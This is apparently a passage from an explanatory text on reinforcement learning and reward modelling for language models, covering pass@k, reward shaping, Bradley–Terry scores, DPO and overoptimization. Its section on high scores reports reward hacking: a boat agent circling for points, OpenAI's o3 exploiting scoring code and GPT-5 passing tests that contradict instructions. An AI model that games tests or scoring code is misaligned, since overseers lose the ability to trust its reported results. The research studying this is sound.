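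*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from 2026 of what computed scores can do by themselves. The team trained a model with a trillion parameters (the network's adjustable settings) without any human-written solutions. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 84.2% of the AIME 2026 problems on a single try. A model with 104 billion parameters solved 65.3% after the same kind of training.

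The developers then went back to the original model, trained it to imitate the short correct solutions produced in the first stage, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the score to 92.5%. Most of the leading models in their comparison, which also learned from many other sources, scored between 95% and 98%.

### Does the training create abilities?

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the original model could already solve a problem, but not reliably, it should succeed at least once when given many tries.

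Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but their untrained versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries) fell. The trained models' solutions were also ones the untrained models were already likely to write.

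One explanation is that the policy learns only from its own attempts, so it cannot build on a solution it never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that as the policy concentrates on its usual solutions, it can lose rare ones that the model would have found before reinforcement learning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but it already succeeded on 23.5% of single tries, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. The study also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

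A similar doubt applies to DeepSeek-R1. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that the base model's training data may have included text written by other companies' models. If so, R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning by imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by making a model reliable at the small steps in a long solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries is only 0.6%, so the solution is out of reach in practice. If training on easier problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem on 35% of single tries.

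AlphaProof also supports this view. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more steps. Lean checked every proof, so lucky guesses cannot explain the difference.

Tang and colleagues found both effects in a single run. Pass@1024 rose at first, so the range of problems the model could solve grew, but then it levelled off while accuracy on a single try kept improving. They still think that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical ideas that are missing from the original training data.

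Results at high values of k need to be read with care, because a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, so guessing doesn't explain their result on that set.

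Much of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. An untrained AlphaZero could in principle play any winning game by choosing random moves, but nobody would say it could already play chess. If a solution appears once in 50 tries before training, it seems fair to call the improvement "reliability". If it would take a million tries, the distinction between reliability and a new ability matters much less. The experiments by Yue and colleagues mostly show improvement on solutions that the model already found fairly often. AlphaProof and the early part of Ring-Zero's training suggest that larger and longer runs can also reach solutions that were much rarer before training.

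### When the reward almost never comes

A reward is sparse if most attempts earn nothing. Ten random moves rarely solve a puzzle, and a weak model may fail a hard maths problem thousands of times in a row. The scores are then accurate but all equal, so the model can't learn from them.

One remedy is to change the problems while keeping the same criterion for success. Tang and colleagues began with easier maths problems and moved to harder ones as the model improved. AlphaProof generates simpler or more general variants of a problem it cannot solve and trains on those first.

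The other remedy is to change the score to also reward progress. A programming task might give partial credit for each test passed. But if six of ten tests expect the output "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.6 without attempting the task. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and the learner may collect the added rewards instead of completing the task. A robot that earns a point for every step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping back, can earn points forever by walking back and forth.

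There is a form of shaping that avoids this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the central result, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each situation a number for how promising it looks. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the added reward is

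F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The learner gains when it moves to a more promising situation and pays when it moves back.

Adding up the discounted shaping rewards shows why this is safe. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do all the later terms in between. After T steps, what remains is

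γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting situation s₀ does not depend on what the learner does. If the potential is zero in every final situation, the first term is zero. Shaping then changes the return of every course of action by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Chess shows why the condition on final situations matters. Let the potential be the learner's material minus the opponent's, with a queen worth 9, and let γ be 1. A learner that sacrifices its queen gets a shaping reward of −9. If it then gives checkmate and the potential of a finished game is zero, the last step gives a shaping reward of +9. The shaping rewards add up to zero, so the return is +1 for the win. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the same win gives a return of 1 − 9 = −8, while a loss with an extra queen gives −1 + 9 = +8. The learner would then keep its pieces and avoid sacrifices,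 even those that win the game.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that depends only on individual steps and leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment must take this form, apart from rescaling the reward as a whole. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check each case. Even with a potential, the guarantee covers only the best policy, not the speed of learning, and Bahrpeyma notes that there is much less theory about when shaping helps. A badly chosen potential can steer the learner towards poor attempts for a long time.

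### High scores without the intended result

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players.

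The program counted the points accurately, consistently and with very little computation, but the points did not correctly represent the goal, which was to win the race. More training would only have made the boat better at circling. Scores in the potential form would have removed the incentive to circle, because the boat would have lost on one part of each circle what it gained on another.

Similar behaviour appears when models write code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some leading models had raised their scores by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that this might be because the models had access to the full scoring code in the research tasks.

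Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured the same tendency in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing unit tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so every pass meant that the model had followed the tests instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time on one version of the benchmark. The tasks were designed to expose this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

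Tang and colleagues observed a cruder case during training in 2026. One version of their format reward checked that the model had marked off its reasoning but not that it stopped after answering. The model began to add endless garbled text after its answers, and its responses quickly grew longer. The added text did not raise the reward, but the program had no rule against it. The developers fixed this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

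### Errors in the checker

A checker can also accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only the first as a way for verifiable rewards to fail. A wrong answer can pass if, for example, the test cases are weak. A program that compares text will mark "0.5" wrong if the reference answer is "1/2", and more complicated expressions have many equivalent forms.

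Tang and colleagues found that rule-based matching became unreliable as their problems got harder. In the later stages, they used another language model to check whether the response agreed with the reference answer. Such a judge can recognize equivalent answers, but a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes, as it can with a reward model.

Accepting wrong answers causes the most trouble on hard problems. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, at random. If the policy solves a problem half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, 52% of them are wrong, because it produces so many more wrong answers. The average update still favours right answers, since they earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones earn 0.02, but the policy needs more attempts to learn the difference.

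Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the policy can learn the pattern. If the same checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that answer scores 1 every time, while a right answer still averages 0.90, so training will favour the wrong answer.

Lean leaves much less room for errors of this kind, but it only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. If the translation from ordinary language changed the meaning of the problem, a valid proof solves a different problem. Such a change did not matter in AlphaProof's training, where any definite statement was good practice, but it would have mattered at the Olympiad, where the proofs had to solve the competition's problems.

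## Turning pairwise preferences into a reward

A reward model turns people's choices between pairs of attempts into a score for every attempt, including the many that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues trained and used theirs in a loop:

1. The policy makes attempts, and the system picks pairs of them.
2. A person looks at each pair and chooses the better attempt.
3. The reward model learns to predict all the choices collected so far.
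4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the predicted reward.
5. The changed policy makes new attempts, people compare some of those, and the reward model learns from the new choices too.

In their system these steps ran at the same time, so the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it.

### From choices to scores

Suppose 100 people compare two essays, A and B, and 80 of them prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each essay a positive strength p and assumes that

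P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Strengths of 4 and 1 would give the observed 80%. Writing each strength as p = exp(r) allows the score r to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings work the same way on a different scale, on which an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points.

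To fit the scores, training minimizes a cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.22 if the reward model gave the winner a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gave the winner only 20%. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ, the probability the model gave to the opposite result, so surprising results change the scores most.

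In the example, each of the 80 choices contributes 1 − σ toward widening the gap, and each of the other 20 contributes σ toward narrowing it. These contributions balance when 80(1 − σ) = 20σ, which gives σ = 0.8. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, and the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Now suppose that B beats a third essay, C, 73% of the time. Their scores differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Adding the two gaps puts A about 2.38 above C, so A should beat C about 92% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore put many attempts on one scale.

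### The zero point and the spacing

Scores of 2.38, 0.99 and 0 for the three essays predict the same choices as 102.38, 100.99 and 100. The zero point is arbitrary, so a positive score doesn't mean an essay is good. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another. This isn't a problem for methods that subtract each prompt's average score before updating the policy.

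When a reward arrives at every step and attempts vary in length, a positive arbitrary constant in the reward favours long attempts, and a negative one favours short attempts. Christiano and colleagues made their tasks run for a fixed time, though for another reason. Ending an attempt whenever the robot fell over would have given the learner a hint about the goal.

The gap between two scores comes from how often people disagree or make mistakes. If 99% of people prefer an essay to a copy of it with one spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If people split evenly between a funny essay and a serious one, the gap is zero, even if they all care a great deal about the choice.

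More careful judges can also widen a gap. If they noticed a flaw in B and chose A 95% of the time instead of 80%, the gap would grow from 1.39 to 2.94, although the essays hadn't changed. If everybody always preferred A, no finite gap would match their choices exactly. A gap of 5 corresponds to choosing A 99.3% of the time and a gap of 10 to 99.995%, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The final gap then depends on technical choices, such as when the developer stops training.

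Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired or distracted judge can get even an obvious comparison wrong. The predicted probability becomes

0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

and never goes above 95%. An observed share of 80% now implies a gap of ln 5, or 1.61, instead of 1.39. The change also limits the damage from a single slip. In the original formula, a wrong choice on a pair with a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, while in the adjusted one no choice can add more than 3.

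### The first large test with deep networks

Researchers had learned rewards from preferences before 2017, mostly on small problems or with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They did not give the learner the tasks' own rewards. Instead, people compared short clips. The reward model scored each clip by adding up its predicted rewards for every step, so it could learn a reward for each step from judgements of whole clips.

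Policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from artificial judges that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes shortly before success. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and equally as useful as the artificial judges' comparisons. They were more useful on one task, where the instructions told people to prefer a four-legged robot that stayed upright, which turned out to be good guidance.

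The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most games, human comparisons did about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

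The method's main purpose was to teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from 800. The researchers gave the feedback for both behaviours themselves.

They also tested the loop without its fifth step, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons came from clumsy play, and a reward model trained only on them captured just part of the goal.

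### From video clips to language models

For language models, the two attempts are usually two answers to the same prompt. Developers typically build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book on learning from human feedback. The network reads the prompt and the complete answer, then gives one score. The loss is the same as for video clips. Developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because the model starts to memorize them if it is trained on them repeatedly.

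InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, learned from rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. These pairs overlap heavily, so treating them as separate evidence made the reward model overfit. OpenAI put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers didn't count six times as much as one with four.

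The Bradley–Terry model is harder to apply to reward modelling than to sport. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking of 130 models, which averaged more than 26,000 comparisons per model. With that much data, each model's score can be estimated separately. In reward modelling, people typically compare each answer only once, and the developer also needs scores for answers that don't exist yet.

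The reward model therefore has to estimate from many different pairs that A beats B 80% of the time, because nobody observes that rate directly. For example, it may learn that people chose the more concise answer in about four out of five similar cases. Its scores depend on both people's choices and the features of a text that the network picks up.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) outlines the derivation, which starts from the best policy π under a drift penalty. This policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the score gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same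 prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))). The developer puts this probability into the usual loss and trains the policy directly. With β = 1, a policy that doubles A's probability and halves B's relative to the reference model implies a score gap of ln 4, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. DPO is simpler than the full loop, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of answers and never tries new ones.

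### Ties and graded preferences

People can't always pick a winner. Christiano and colleagues let them mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They dropped the second kind and counted a tie as half a win for each side:

loss = −z × ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − z) × ln σ(r_B − r_A)

Here z is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie. A tie pulls the two scores together, since its loss is lowest when they are equal.

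Liu, Pan and colleagues extend this to graded preferences by using intermediate values of z. If "slightly better" counts as z = 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, and rises if the gap widens further. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer this answer. This gives the grade a clear meaning in terms of agreement, but an annotator who says "much better" because the other answer contains a dangerous error is reporting how serious the error is.

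They tested the idea with labels from a large reward model rather than from people. On a separate benchmark, a small Llama model trained on plain two-way choices predicted 76.7% of preferences correctly. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, and five grades raised it to 81.0%. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties and gained nothing more from five grades. The conditions were favourable because the simulated annotators used the grades exactly as the method assumes.

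A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Accuracy on the benchmark changed little and irregularly as ties went from none to three quarters of the data. A reward model trained only on ties learned nothing useful, since giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. The clearest benefit of ties was less overconfidence. With a quarter of the data tied, the Gemma model's loss on test comparisons fell from 6.48 to 0.60, probably because ties stop the gaps between scores from growing.

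The Rao–Kupper model instead predicts ties explicitly. It adds a parameter λ, and the probability that A wins outright becomes exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + λ exp(r_B)). With λ = 2 and equal scores, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have probability 1/3. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider this useful for football, where a draw is a possible final result, but unnecessary for a reward model, which only has to score answers.

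Meta tried another use of grades in its Llama 2 language model. It subtracted a margin m inside the loss:

−ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

In Lambert's example, a person rates one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. A score gap of 3 would normally give a loss of only 0.05, but with the margin the loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary version gives for a gap of zero. The reward model therefore has to separate the answers much further. Unlike a value of z below 1, a margin sets no upper limit on the gap. It also arbitrarily treats one step on the rating scale as one unit of score.

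Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought little improvement at larger scale. Annotators still chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta discarded comparisons with the two weakest grades and treated the two strongest as equal, so training used only which response the annotator preferred.

### Which pairs to ask about

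Human comparisons are expensive, so it helps to ask about the pairs that will improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to how much an answer would improve the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues suggest estimating the value of the information directly.

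A reward model learns little from comparisons between nearly identical answers. It has to learn which features make answers better, but these answers barely differ in any feature, so people's choices between them are mostly noise. Close comparisons are more useful when two scores are fixed and only the gap between them is unknown. In that case, a comparison that could go either way gives about 25 times as much information as one that goes the same way 99% of the time.

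Sun and colleagues took ten ranked answers to each prompt and paired either the two in the middle or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the selected answers at all. Comparing answers to different prompts helped greatly in this case and also helped with random pairs, but it made little difference when the pairs contained the best and worst answers. However, the judges were reward models, and people may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax law.

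How the pairs connect also matters. If people compare only A with B and C with D, their choices can't show whether A is better than C. In a reward model, shared features can link the pairs, so the effect is harder to see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity that takes this into account. They prove that the error bound shrinks when the comparisons are better connected, and that large gaps between scores make it easier to get the order right.

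They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on the two safety datasets gave 74% to 75% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had smaller gaps but much better connectivity to the test questions, gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data, with large gaps and fairly good connectivity, gave 82%, though some of its advantage must come from matching the test data.

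### When the formula is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that the odds of people preferring A to C equal the odds of their preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of their preferring B to C. Real preferences need not follow this rule. People might prefer A to B for its style and B to C for its accuracy, yet be almost evenly divided between A and C.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the assumption holds if, for any given prompt, the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The assumption is doubtful when, for instance, a developer creates each winning answer by correcting the losing one, because the winning answer then depends on the losing one.

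When real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still finds scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores give the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real preferences, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs people compare.

Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, as before, but A beats C only 60% of the time. If nobody compares A with C, the model predicts that A beats C 92% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit predicts 74% for A against C, 66% for A against B and 59% for B against C. This fit ranks the three in the right order, but all three percentages are wrong. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the formula.

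Pukdee and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial test with 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons that followed the formula, predicted preferences were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. When the data didn't follow the formula, the error was still 6.6 points, even though the scores had settled close to the theoretical best fit.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and they question whether it needs this formula to do so. The simpler method they propose labels each answer "won" or "lost" according to the result of its comparison, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the answer alone. The classifier's logit serves as the score.

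In more than 12,000 training runs with simulated annotators, Bradley–Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifier did better, and its performance fell less as the error rate rose towards 38%. Human preference data often have error rates in that higher range, so the result favours the classifier in many practical cases.

However, the experiments measured success by choosing the best of 500 answers, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Policy-gradient training uses those gaps, so two reward models that rank answers identically can produce different policies. Even a perfect ranking can leave out how much each choice matters. The evidence shows that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary for selecting answers, but not that it is unnecessary for reinforcement learning.

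### When more optimization makes the results worse

A policy trained against a reward model will usually get higher scores from it, but its answers may not keep getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference between the scores and the quality of the answers. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models.

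True quality rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas describe the gain in true quality:

- best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

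Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A drift penalty, like stopping early, kept the policy from going as far, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without the penalty. This last result may depend on the training settings.

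Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing answers with a high learned reward then selects equally for quality and noise, so each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true quality on average. True quality would therefore keep rising with the learned reward.

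Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

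*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A policy has three possible answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and it produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature, which is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the other two. The learned rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would do well in an ordinary test. The table shows the best policy for different strengths of the drift penalty, β.

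| Training | Share of the worst answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Stronger training finds the rare answer that the reward model overrates.

Later studies found similar declines elsewhere. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. According to Wang and colleagues, the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. *CriticHack* (2026), a study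 of visual rewards for robots, notes that researchers have also observed it in image generators.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible curves besides the rise and fall, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that optimization makes more common. Average accuracy on a fixed test set can't show whether they do, because the policy's answers move away from those in the test set.

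Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

Letting the policy move further when there are few comparisons brings no benefit and risks a decline, while additional comparisons are wasted if the limit on movement is tight. The number of comparisons and the allowed KL divergence should therefore grow together, though ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the divergence by only about 2.3.

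Taken literally, the formula means that a trillion comparisons would produce only twice the gain of 1,000. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable quality for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted that model's results almost equally well but did worse for the larger ones. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

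The formula also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance. New comparisons during training can do better, because they cover the answers that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the policy covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. This would add b × d × ln k to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain from one round. They derived this formula from their single-round results and did not test it. It must fail when k is large enough, because the gain can't keep growing forever as the rounds get shorter.

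## Turning ratings of single attempts into a reward

A rating is already a number, so the simplest way to learn from ratings is regression, in which a reward model looks at an attempt and predicts its grade. Training minimizes the squared error

(r − g)²

where r is the prediction and g is the grade that a person gave. If two people grade the same clip 2 and 7, the total error is lowest at their mean, r = 4.5.

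Like any use of raw grades as rewards, regression treats the steps between grades as equal, so the loss is the same for predicting 6 instead of 7 as for predicting 2 instead of 3. Suppose a 7 means that a bridge design will hold and a 6 means that it will almost hold, while a 2 and a 3 are both useless. The difference between 6 and 7 is then the one that matters, but the loss doesn't train the reward model to predict it more accurately than the difference between 2 and 3.

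Regression also adopts the zero point of the rating scale, which comparisons don't determine. This is a problem if a person grades every step and attempts vary in length. On a scale from 1 to 7, ten poor steps graded 2 add up to 20, and three very good steps graded 6 add up to 18, so the learner would get more reward for the longer, worse attempt. Subtracting 4 from every grade changes the totals to −20 and +6. The developer has to choose where zero should be, because the grades don't determine it.

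### Predicting a trainer's praise

Some researchers have people train a learner much as they would train a dog, by praising or scolding it while it acts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method of this kind called TAMER:

1. The learner acts, and the trainer presses one key to approve or another to disapprove.
2. A model of the trainer compares this signal with its own prediction for that action in that situation, and moves the prediction towards the signal.
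3. In the next situation, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up future rewards, TAMER does not add up future praise. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has considered an action's long-term effects before approving of it. Adding up praise can also do harm, because learners that maximize total praise often find cycles of behaviour that collect it repeatedly, like the robot that walks back and forth for points (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*).

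Timing is a practical difficulty. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a steep hill, the learner chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, but people need at least 200 milliseconds to react. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over the actions taken between 200 and 600 milliseconds before the key press.

Human signals made learning much faster at the start but did not lead to the best final performance. In Tetris, nine people trained learners that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic method in the comparison reached about 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and had learned almost nothing after 500. In Mountain Car, learners with human trainers were ahead for the first five tries, then a well-tuned automatic learner caught up.

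Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so that the same action earns less praise later.

### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and +50, for strong praise, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad (walking straight across the green squares), alright (avoiding them by a detour) or good (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour.

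The first step of that third round was the same for everybody, but the feedback was not:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. So a trainer who judges one action at a time, on a scale with fixed labels, may still be comparing it with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent.

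Their method, COACH, treats the trainer's signal f as an advantage and puts it straight into the policy gradient:

change in the policy = step size × f × (gradient of log p)

This fits the way trainers tend to give less praise over time. Once the learner almost always takes the best action, that action is barely better than its average behaviour, so the action's advantage is close to zero. The trainer can then stop praising it without undoing what the learner has learned, because a signal of zero doesn't change the learner's behaviour.

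The dog experiment supports the general idea more strongly than it supports the exact formula. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing nothing new in the third round, so the advantage of that step was zero, but trainers rated the step −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the detour with the better route they wanted the dog to learn.

One of COACH's designers used it to teach a real wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave one large reward for the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simplest behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons. Because the only trainer had helped design COACH, the test shows what the method can do more than how well it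 would work for ordinary users.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks that take only screen pixels as input. Their learner learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To get more out of each signal, they stored old feedback and trained on it repeatedly, correcting for how likely the action was under the old policy. This doesn't correct for changes in what the feedback means, since praise for an action that was once an improvement may be out of date after the policy changes.

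### Two readings of the same "good"

Suppose a robot sees a ball and can stay or go. Its trainer wants it to stay, and praised it heavily the first time it did. The robot now stays most of the time. The trainer finds this unremarkable and gives it a single "good", worth +1.

- **TAMER** predicts a signal of 5 for staying and 4 for going. A signal of 1 is much lower than expected, so the prediction for staying falls. If it moves halfway, it drops to 3, and next time the robot goes.
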